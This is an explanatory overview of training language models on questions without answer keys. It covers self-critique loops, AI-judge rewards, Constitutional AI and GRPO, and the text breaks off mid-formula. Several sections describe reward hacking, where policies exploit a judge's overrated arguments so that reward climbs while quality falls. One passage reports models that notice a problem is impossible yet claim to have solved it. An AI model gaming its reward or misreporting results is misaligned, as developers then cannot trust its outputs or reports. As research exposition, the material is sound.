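# Self-critique and AI-feedback training for reasoning tasks without checkable answers

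## What does it mean to train a model on questions without an answer key?

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text. Much of its later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, a computer can work out the reward mechanically by comparing an answer with an answer key, running code against a test suite, or passing a proof to a proof checker. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

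Many questions have no answer key, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory or which strategy for managing the risks of advanced AI is soundest. Developers have two main ways to improve a model's answers to these questions. In self-critique, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores the answers and developers use the scores as the reward. Both methods replace the answer key with a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

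### A competition problem and a moral theory

Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999. To train on one of its problems, the model, called the policy, writes a batch of solutions, say eight. A short program extracts the final number from each solution and compares it with the answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares each solution with the rest of its batch. The version in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the batch's average reward from each solution's reward. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the model more likely to write text like the right solutions and less likely to write text like the wrong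 ones.

Style has no effect on this reward, so a fluent, confident solution that ends in the wrong number earns nothing. But Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that flawed reasoning earns full marks if it happens to reach the right number.

The same procedure doesn't work for the question of whether utilitarianism is correct, because there is no established answer to put in the key. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Professional philosophers divide about evenly between consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), deontology and virtue ethics. If a developer entered "yes" anyway, the policy would learn to answer "yes", probably within a few updates, but its moral reasoning would not improve.

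### Conceptual questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions without an answer key "conceptual". These questions have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling them, but people can still make progress on them by considering and debating arguments. The paper's standard examples are ethics, free will and consciousness.

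A question can be hard without being conceptual. The Riemann hypothesis is hard, but everyone agrees that a proof would settle it. Finding out whether a chemical causes cancer may take years of expensive trials, but toxicologists know which trials to run. A conceptual question must also be one where argument can make progress, which excludes pure matters of taste, where two people can only report what they like. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. In voting theory, whether a list of axioms is inconsistent is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one.

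The interest in training models on these questions comes largely from people who work on AI risk. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, which presents a set of benchmarks for this kind of reasoning, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the work of reducing that risk is conceptual, including how to govern AI, how to align it, and how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. If AI systems could do this work as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it than people could unaided, so it may matter a lot whether they can do it before dangerous capabilities arrive. The worry is that they won't, because current training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and models are typically worse where feedback is scarce. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a pattern consistent with this in its *june 2026 progress report* (2026).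 Agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse on challenges that needed strategic judgment. This only loosely supports the claim about conceptual work, since strategic judgment is not the same as philosophy.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues base their project on the idea that people may be able to score an argument even when nobody can score its conclusion. They hold that on philosophical questions, arguments are easier to assess than conclusions, and easier still when presented alongside existing claims and replies. They also hold that assessing arguments ultimately helps people reach conclusions.

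In one test case, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects. Bob might bring up trolley cases. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would refuse to push a man into its path to save the same five, which suggests that their moral intuitions respond to more than consequences. Or Bob might point out that utilitarianism compares totals of well-being, and if the universe already contains an infinite amount, adding more doesn't change the total.

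A reader with no settled view of utilitarianism can still say a lot about how good the two objections are. Both are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. If she defends utilitarianism only for finite cases, the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant. If she has already admitted that her theory has counterintuitive results and explained why she accepts them, repeating the trolley cases is a weak response. The trolley objection challenges a more central part of the theory, but the infinity objection is easier to make watertight because the trolley objection always relies on intuition.

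Most of these assessments concern how an objection relates to a position, such as whether it is relevant, how central its target is, and whether anyone has already replied to it. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on all of these. But asking how much the trolley intuition should count against the theory nearly returns the assessor to the original dispute, since a committed utilitarian will say that the intuition is a bias and should count for little.

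Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. When a small group of experts rated objections separately and then discussed their differences, they came to agree closely on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. They remained divided over another objection, which targeted the view that lack of money does not make a person less free because only interference by others can do that. The objection was that this view oddly counts someone whose government removed their legs at birth as unfree, but not someone born without legs. Ratings of its strength ran from 0.30 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments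 reduces subjectivity a good deal without removing it, and they concede that other raters might have produced other results. That concession deserves some weight, since there were only a handful of raters and they mostly worked on the project together.

### The parts of the machine

One small task can introduce the rest of the vocabulary. The policy receives an argument and must write an objection to it. The argument, from the same dataset, is: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. It is supposed to show that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since Hume have denied.

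Suppose the policy writes two objections. The first is that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". The second is that the premise that all her beliefs are true implicitly contains one, because it supports the conclusion only if it means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The first objection sounds plausible but fails, because that somebody holds a moral belief is a plain fact about her, and would be one even if there were no moral truths. The second succeeds. Three expert raters gave the first objection strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1, and all three gave the second a 1.

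In RLAIF, a judge model, rather than an expert, reads the argument and the objection and returns a score. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for instance, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask their judge for a verdict eight times and use the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75.

Often the judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out a common way of turning one into a reward. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is

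$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is 1 for true and 0 for false. Criteria with negative weights work as penalties. Imagine a rubric that gives 5 points for attacking a premise the argument needs, 3 for showing that this premise is not purely factual, and 2 for containing no false statement. A perfectly accurate judge would give the objection to the belief premise 5 points out of 10. It attacks a premise that the argument needs, and gets everything else wrong, and still takes home half the reward. Cooper and colleagues avoid this in their own rubric by multiplying: they anchor the overall score to how central the target is times how strong the attack on it is, and 1 × 0 is 0. Small decisions of this sort determine what the policy learns.

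A critic is a model that writes objections to the policy's answer. Here the answer is itself an objection, so a useful critic would reply that a report of a belief is not an "ought". In self-critique, the policy writes objections to its own answer.

The usual argument is that a policy can learn from a judge no more capable than itself because recognising good work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues make this precise by comparing the average quality of a model's single answers with the average quality of the answers it picks as best from $N$ of its own. If the picked answers are better for some $N$, the model has a generation-verification gap, which training can exploit. They found such a gap in short fiction, with quality judged by a stronger model. That result doesn't guarantee that a model can pick the better of the two objections about Aunt Dahlia.

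Claude Opus 4, a good model, badly overrated the failed objection when acting as judge, giving it 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. Cooper and colleagues count this among its largest mistakes on their data, so the score is unlikely to be typical, but it is an example of a false positive, a bad argument that the judge accepts as good. If this judge supplied the reward, the policy could learn to object "your premise already contains an ought" everywhere, because that objection scores 0.9. Its reward would go up without its objections getting any better, which is called reward hacking. Motwani and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a story-writing model on a fixed rubric. Its training reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its stories showed no consistent improvement over those of the untrained model.

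To detect reward hacking, an experimenter needs a measure of quality that is separate from the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a gold-standard judge, a stronger model whose scores they treat as the truth and keep out of the policy's reward. Treating the scores this way is convenient for running experiments, but the judge is also a model and makes its own errors.

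### What the experiments are about

Researchers call any task without a mechanical check "non-verifiable", a term that covers tasks with little in common. Short fiction, for example, is a matter of taste. For most purposes, a story that readers prefer is a better story, so their approval is nearly the goal itself.

Research reports and health advice are partly checkable. We can check whether a citation supports a claim or a dose is safe, but there is no answer key for whether a report is complete or well organised. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style as separate dimensions of quality in open-ended answers. Only factuality can be checked in much the same way as a maths answer. According to *RubricEM* (2026), most open work on training research agents uses short-answer or otherwise verifiable questions as a proxy for writing full reports.

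Conceptual questions are harder to train on than questions where approval is the goal or the facts can be looked up, because a popular argument can be invalid and there may be few facts to check. There is also less evidence about training on them. Chen and colleagues describe how training on rubrics spread beyond verifiable tasks, with examples that include creative writing, open question answering, deep research, medical consultation and emotional support. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) does address conceptual questions, by having language models repeatedly propose counterexamples to the analysis of a concept and then revise it.

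Other researchers use mathematics as a stand-in. Kenton and colleagues trained on competition-style problems and hid the answer key from the reward, so the policy was rewarded only on the judge's assessment. They then used the key to measure how accuracy had changed. This is a sensible design, and the only kind that measures correctness directly, but mathematics is an imperfect stand-in. An error in a calculation occurs at a definite step that a critic can point to and a judge can recalculate, while the dispute about the person born without legs has no such step. Applying results from mathematics to philosophy therefore requires assuming that judges miss bad arguments in roughly the way they miss bad calculations.

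### Three uses for a critique

A model can use a critique while it is answering. The model drafts an objection to the belief premise, a critic points out the mistake, and the model rewrites the draft to object to the truth premise instead. The user gets a better answer, but the model's weights have not changed, so it will make the same mistake again.

Developers can also train on the results. They might train the policy to imitate the revised objection, or train it on the draft and the revision as a pair, with the revision labeled as better. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is the best-known early example.

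The critique can instead set the reward, as in RLAIF. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that standard reinforcement learning keeps the judge's score and discards the analysis behind it. For example, an objection that misreads a premise and one that is merely vague might both get 0.3, and the policy gets no information about how they differ.

Mistakes in evaluating answers do more harm during training than when the model is answering a question. A bad critique of one draft spoils only that answer, but if the judge that supplies the reward consistently overrates a certain bad argument, training will teach the policy to produce it.

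### Persuasive and correct

An argument is persuasive if readers tend to accept it, and correct if its premises are true and support its conclusion. The objection to the belief premise persuaded Claude Opus 4 but is incorrect. An argument can easily be both persuasive and correct, since good reasons help persuade people. But clear prose, a confident tone and familiar-sounding reasoning also persuade people and models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges systematically underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, and warns that such a signal would teach a policy to write worse.

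Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes its answers more persuasive to that judge, because the training rewards the judge's approval. It makes the answers more correct only to the extent that this approval depends on correctness. In the mathematics experiment of Kenton and colleagues, a policy trained only on the judge's verdicts became more accurate at first, then lost accuracy while its reward kept rising.

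They could see this because they had the answer key. Without one, they note, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which counts ethical deliberation among the non-verifiable tasks, goes further, claiming that without a true answer to compare against, a plausible fabricated step and a valid one look the same from the text alone. That claim is too strong, since three raters told the two objections about Aunt Dahlia apart from the text alone. But doing so took knowledge of the subject and about five to fifteen minutes of reading per objection, and a training run needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

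## Does repeated self-critique improve an answer when the model is not retrained?

The simplest form of self-critique uses three prompts. The model first writes a draft, then critiques it by looking for problems, and then revises it given the question, the draft and the critique. The revision becomes the new draft, and the last two steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the model finds nothing left to fix.

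Self-critique, like AI judging, rests on the hope that finding flaws is easier than avoiding them. A model writes its answer from left to right and can't erase an early mistake, while a critic can read the whole draft and check one narrow point at a time. A model that objects to the Aunt Dahlia argument because its first premise contains the word "ought" might still answer correctly if asked only whether a report of someone's belief is a moral claim.

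But the critic is the same model as the writer. If it wrote the bad objection because it mistakes reports of moral beliefs for moral claims, it will probably approve the draft for the same reason. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), revision may just rephrase the error when the critique shares the draft's misconception. Rereading also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of verbal feedback.

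The loop can also do damage, because a model that has to find problems may find some in a good answer. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of questions right, and one round of the loop fixes a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s.$$

A model that is right 95% of the time has nineteen right answers for every wrong one. Self-critique therefore lowers its accuracy unless $r$, the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, is at least nineteen times $s$, the fraction of right answers it makes wrong.

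### Self-Refine and the dispute over self-correction

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, made this loop popular. It helped most on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. In results reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on writing dialogue replies and from 3.8 to 36.2 on rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller.

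Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reported that repeated self-critique made reasoning worse. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer to a maths problem, but when it changed one, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

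Huang and colleagues explained why earlier papers had reported gains on the same benchmarks. Some of the loops compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once it was right. This sets $s$ to zero, so accuracy cannot fall, but the loop is unnecessary if the key is available. Self-Refine had a different problem on one writing task, where its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. In a rerun with the original prompts, the loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and the loop lowered the score to 75.1.

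Critique was also less accurate than majority voting when both used nine responses. Three copies of a model that criticised each other's answers scored 83.0% on the maths problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Models have changed a lot since 2023, and it is no longer right to say flatly that they cannot correct their own reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of open-weight models corrected errors planted in their written reasoning as they went on writing, even without special training in long reasoning. Reasoning models now do a lot of this correction before they give an answer. Researchers still disagree about whether another round of critique improves a finished answer.

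Repeated self-critique may improve the answers of small models without retraining. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique to a revision loop raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 maths problems. The model's score on the 2025 AIME also rose from zero to 6.67%, but that is only two of the thirty problems.

Stronger models gain very little from repeated self-critique. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models up to five turns on each of 1,000 problems, which include bar-exam essays and humanities questions as well as maths. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. Between the first turn and the fifth, pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, a small gain for the computing that five turns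 require. Law was a partial exception, with a gain of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1. The scoring does not count improvements that fall short of a full pass.

People seem to benefit more than models from reviewing their own answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers and five models answer questions, then review their answers and keep or change them. On a multiple-choice maths test, the crowdworkers' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while no model's accuracy changed by as much as 1.5 points. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's score from the text of the review, people's guesses became more accurate after review and all five models' guesses became less accurate. Part of the models' decline came from a prompt that asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, and a more neutral prompt reduced it. The five models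 were old, such as GPT-4o, but two from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern.

Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that a model rereading its own answer gets no new information, so it can't become less uncertain about the right one. This explanation must be incomplete, because the crowdworkers got no new information either. A maths question already determines its answer, so a bad first attempt may need more thought rather than more information, and a second pass could supply that. The experiment shows that these models didn't use the second pass that way, but it doesn't rule out that other models could.

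### The Counterexample Game

Unlike these experiments, *The Counterexample Game*, which the philosopher Daniel Drucker and the linguist Kyle Mahowald published in May 2026, tests the loop on philosophy. Its subject is conceptual analysis, the attempt to state necessary and sufficient conditions for something to fall under a concept. Philosophers test such definitions with counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back debts, and Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it to you.

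Drucker wrote simple starting definitions for 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. A friend, for instance, is "a person you like who also likes you". One model instance then wrote a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the cycle repeated. In 120 mixed-model chains of 50 rounds each (6,000 cycles in total), each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In another 120 chains of ten rounds each (1,200 cycles), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the revisions. The models saw the full history in half the chains and only the current definition in the other half. Opus 4.5 also judged whether the counterexamples were valid and rated the definitions.

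In the mixed-model chains, the rated accuracy of the definitions rose a little over the first two rounds and then levelled off. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, and their conciseness rating fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% in the last round. Opus did better playing against itself, but its share of valid counterexamples also fell, from 69% in the first round to between 17% and 30% in the last five. Seeing the history didn't help Opus, as 35% of its counterexamples were valid with the history and 36% without it.

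The drop in valid counterexamples probably doesn't mean that the definitions were improving, because the accuracy ratings did not keep rising. The design also required a counterexample in every round, whether or not a valid one existed, and then a repair.

For example, the chain for "game" starts from the definition "an activity done for fun". The first counterexample is a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. All five human raters and Opus accepted this objection. A model then repaired the definition.

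The second counterexample is children's make-believe with no fixed rules, offered as a game that the repaired definition leaves out. Four of the five human raters rejected it, because they don't think that make-believe without rules is a game. If they are right, the definition was correct to leave it out. The fifth rater found it plausible that it is a game. Opus accepted the counterexample too, claiming that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage all classify make-believe this way. (Game theory is the study of strategic choice, so it is an odd authority to cite here.)

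The procedure requires a repair anyway. Suppose the definition requires rules, as the objection implies, and the next model adds "or free imaginative play". The definition now includes daydreaming, which is not a game, so the next critic has a valid counterexample, but to a clause that should never have been added. The obvious repair is yet another clause. These wordings are made up, but Drucker and Mahowald report that in the real chains, the longer definitions became more and more like lists of special cases, even though the instructions told the models not to merely list exceptions. Some chains also reversed earlier changes. In the Opus chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

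The figures for valid counterexamples are probably too high, because Opus is a lenient judge. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of them. Individual raters disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

Opus still agreed with the raters more than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and individual raters, and from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of raters. Opus seems to agree with a philosopher about as well as two philosophers agree with each other, but it is more lenient.

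Only Opus rated the definitions themselves, so the finding that accuracy levelled off depends on one lenient model. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't have people play the game, so nobody knows whether philosophers would do better over ten quick rounds. The models they tested are now out of date. By October 2026, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) was comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6-Astra, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the game on models of that generation. Newer models may well write better counterexamples. It is less clear whether they would make better use of them, since that paper's main finding is that models can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

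### A loop that reports gains

Other researchers do report gains on open-ended tasks without retraining. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, allow only one revision per answer. One model writes a draft, and a second model scores it on criteria such as correctness and completeness. A formula combines the scores into a total. The second model describes the draft's weakest point and suggests one small fix. The first model makes the fix, and the second model scores the revision. The user gets the revision only if its total is more than 0.01 higher than the draft's, and otherwise gets the draft.

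Xu and colleagues call the criteria and formula together a verifier, and they test verifiers before using them. They take an answer and damage a copy in one respect, for example by deleting its most informative sentences or inserting an unsupported claim. A good verifier should prefer the original. If $p_j$ is the share of cases in which it does so for damage of type $j$, they choose the verifier with the highest value of

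$$\min_j\,(2p_j - 1),$$

which is its score on the type of damage that it detects worst. An average would let a verifier that catches every deletion get away with missing invented claims. During a run, the system can replace the verifier with a better one, and it stores general tips from accepted repairs for use on later tasks. That store is part of the "harness", the prompts and memory around the model.

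They tested the loop on six benchmarks covering general chat requests, stories and other writing, long conversations, and the free-form problems from *RefineBench*. A judge, Qwen3.5-397B, compared each final answer with one that the same model had written without the loop. Counting ties as half a win, it preferred the loop's answers 59.0% of the time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 57.2% for one with 27 billion. A simpler loop, in which an ordinary AI judge criticised the draft and decided whether to accept the revision, scored 48.0% and 46.9%, which by this measure is slightly worse than leaving the draft alone.

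No human rated any of these answers. For the larger model, Xu and colleagues looked for extra criteria by comparing its answers with those of Qwen3.5-397B, the model that later judged the results, so the loop may have steered answers toward that judge's preferences. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the larger model's score also rose with GPT-4.1 as judge, from 51.6 to 60.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. The smaller model also improved on three mechanically checked benchmarks, from an average of 36.1% to 38.5%. Maths went up by 2.6 points and code didn't change.

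Most of the benefit came from the single repair. Without it, the smaller model's result on Arena-Hard fell from 58.3% to 50.8%. Keeping the first verifier throughout lowered the result by less than two points, so the "co-evolution" in the title adds fairly little.

### What makes the difference

Repeated self-critique helps most when the model has outside information. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist for each problem, its pass rate reached 75.8% after five turns, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. They conclude that models can often fix flaws but fail to identify which ones to fix. That is probably right, but the checklists may also have revealed some of the expected content, since Lee and colleagues produced most of them from reference answers.

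Telling a model whether its answer is right can make self-critique more effective. Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o whether each of its answers to the maths test was right, without revealing the correct answer. Its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 79.1% when it reconsidered without help. When told an answer was wrong, it found the right one only 33.4% of the time, no better than guessing among the three remaining options. Overall accuracy was still higher because the model no longer changed its right answers.

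*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost every new system in the literature it surveys bases its critiques on an outside signal, such as running code, a search or a solver. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) gives the example of CRITIC, which uses search and code execution to check a draft. Conceptual questions offer less to check. A search can show that somebody has already answered an objection, and a proof checker can test whether a formalised argument is valid, but neither can determine whether make-believe is a game. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also reports that self-correction without an outside signal still has some value for explicit, checkable constraints. A philosophical answer has a few of these, such as the requirement that an objection attack a premise the argument actually contains.

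An independent critic is the next best option. Tayal and colleagues cite work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than the model's own critiques did, but they warn that critics with the same biases will agree with each other. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes critics that also learn to give feedback a particular writer model will use. Independence does not make up for a lack of ability, however. In the Counterexample Game, mixed-model chains drew on three developers' models, and only 21% of their counterexamples were valid, compared with 36% when Opus 4.5 played alone. Drucker and Mahowald attribute the difference mainly to Opus being more capable.

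The loop also needs a step that can reject bad objections. In the Counterexample Game, every objection led to a repair. A filter based on Opus's verdicts would have missed the make-believe case but stopped some other bad objections. For example, one critic attacked a definition of "neighbor" that required close proximity by describing a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. Opus and the human raters all rejected this objection because what counts as close depends on the place.

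Xu and colleagues provide a better test of such filters. All of their competing methods also rejected revisions that scored no better than the draft, and most still averaged below 50%, so a rejection rule depends on the quality of the judgment behind it. Their own verifier was useful but far from perfect. A separate model outside the loop scored the smaller model's revisions on a writing benchmark. Among the revisions the verifier had accepted, 99 were better than the draft and 33 were worse. Among those it had rejected, 132 were better and 123 were worse, so it discarded many improvements. In one failed repair on Arena-Hard, the verifier wrongly flagged a correct step in a derivation. The model then deleted the derivation and left only the final answer. The verifier accepted this revision because its correctness score went up, so the filter did not prevent the make-believe problem.

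Finally, one or two rounds is a sensible limit unless something outside the model can show that a further round helped. Rated accuracy in the Counterexample Game levelled off after about two rounds, and Tao and colleagues found almost no further gain after the first revision. Models are poor at deciding when to stop. In *RefineBench* they typically stopped around the third or fourth turn, although even the best model was failing more than two thirds of the problems. Waiting until the text stops changing isn't safe either. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes repeated revision as pulling a text towards wording that the model prefers, and the text can settle there without being right.

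## How does a critique become a training signal?

Anthropic's Constitutional AI first trained a model to imitate its own revised answers, then used AI judgments to set the model's reward. Most current methods use only the second step.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to decline harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then used a standard prompt to have the model identify ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They used another prompt to have it rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised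 against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs of instructions, called principles, which together made up the "constitution". The model critiqued and revised its answer to each of about 183,000 prompts in four rounds, using a randomly chosen principle in each round. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. The training text paired each question with a revised answer and left out the critiques, so the new model learned to give that kind of answer straight away.

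The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them. Presumably the instruction to remove harmful content was enough, because the model could already identify breaking into a network as wrong. An instruction to remove mistakes would help much less if the model can't identify which premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument contains the hidden "ought".

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model was given the conversation, one principle and both answers, marked A and B, and had to choose between them. Under one principle, it had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A" and "B" as the label, rather than only its choice, so a label might be 0.8 for A and 0.2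 for B.

They used these labels to train a preference model, which gives any single answer a score $r$. Training adjusts the scores so that

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

comes close to the label. To match a label of 0.8, the two scores must differ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning then used the preference model's score as the reward.

The size of these gaps affects what the policy learns. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always favored one answer strongly, so the labels were close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6. Policies trained on such labels wrote more extreme answers, so Bai and colleagues clamped every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the feedback model's choices but limited the gap to about 0.41.

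Even so, policies that trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy followed a sound reply with "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The preference model evidently gave high scores to such reassurance, and the policy learned to add it everywhere.

Constitutional AI adapts an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that a model does. Any bias in the model's preferences carries through to the policy.

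Bai and colleagues made this swap only for harmlessness, and their 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness still came from people. Harmlessness is also relatively easy to judge, since the model that recommended the hacking app could immediately explain what was wrong with doing so. The experiment was not meant to show that a model can judge correctness on hard questions, and it provides little evidence that it can.

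### Scoring answers directly

A preference model learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those examples, and the preference model's scores become less reliable. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, addressed this by replacing the preference model with a general-purpose language model that rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Human annotators preferred the resulting summaries to those from a version that used a preference model trained on the same language model's choices.

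The judge no longer depends on a stale set of examples, but the policy may still find answers that the judge evaluates poorly.

A single whole-number rating is a coarse reward, because several answers may all get a 6. Researchers therefore often use the expected score,

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the score $x$. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.2 to a score of 5, 0.5 to a score of 6 and 0.3 to a score of 7. The expected score is $1.0 + 3.0 + 2.1 = 6.1$. Another answer might also have 6 as its likeliest score but lean towards 5, giving 5.8. Liu and colleagues use this method on a scale from 0 to 9 because it separates answers that whole numbers would leave tied.

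### How a group of scores changes the policy

A score of 6.1 means little by itself. It might be the best answer the policy can write to a difficult question, or a poor answer to an easy one. Earlier algorithms dealt with this by training another model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, instead compares several answers to the same question, as in the earlier competition example. It subtracts the group's average reward and also divides by the spread, which gives each answer an advantage,

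$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\operatorname{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose the policy writes four objections to an argument, and an accurate judge scores them 3, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.80, so the best objection has an advantage of $2.5/1.80 \approx 1.39$. If the judge instead mistakenly gives the worst objection a 9, the mean becomes 7 and the standard deviation about 1.58.

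| Objection | Accurate score | Advantage | Score with the mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1.39 | 9 | 1.26 |
| B | 5 | −0.28 | 5 | −1.26 |
| C | 6 | 0.28 | 6 | −0.63 |
| D | 8 | 1.39 | 8 | 0.63 |

The worst objection now gets the strongest reinforcement. The mistake also affects objections the judge scored correctly. C was slightly above average and is now below it, so the update makes it less likely. D is still the best of the four, but its advantage has fallen by more than half.

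If the judge gave all four objections one point too many, the mean would also rise by one and the advantages would stay the same. Leniency like Claude Opus 4.5's in the Counterexample Game therefore does harm only to the extent that it favours some bad answers over better ones.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token (a word or piece of a word), let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Leaving aside an optional penalty for drifting from the starting model, the algorithm maximises the average of

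$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}\right),$$

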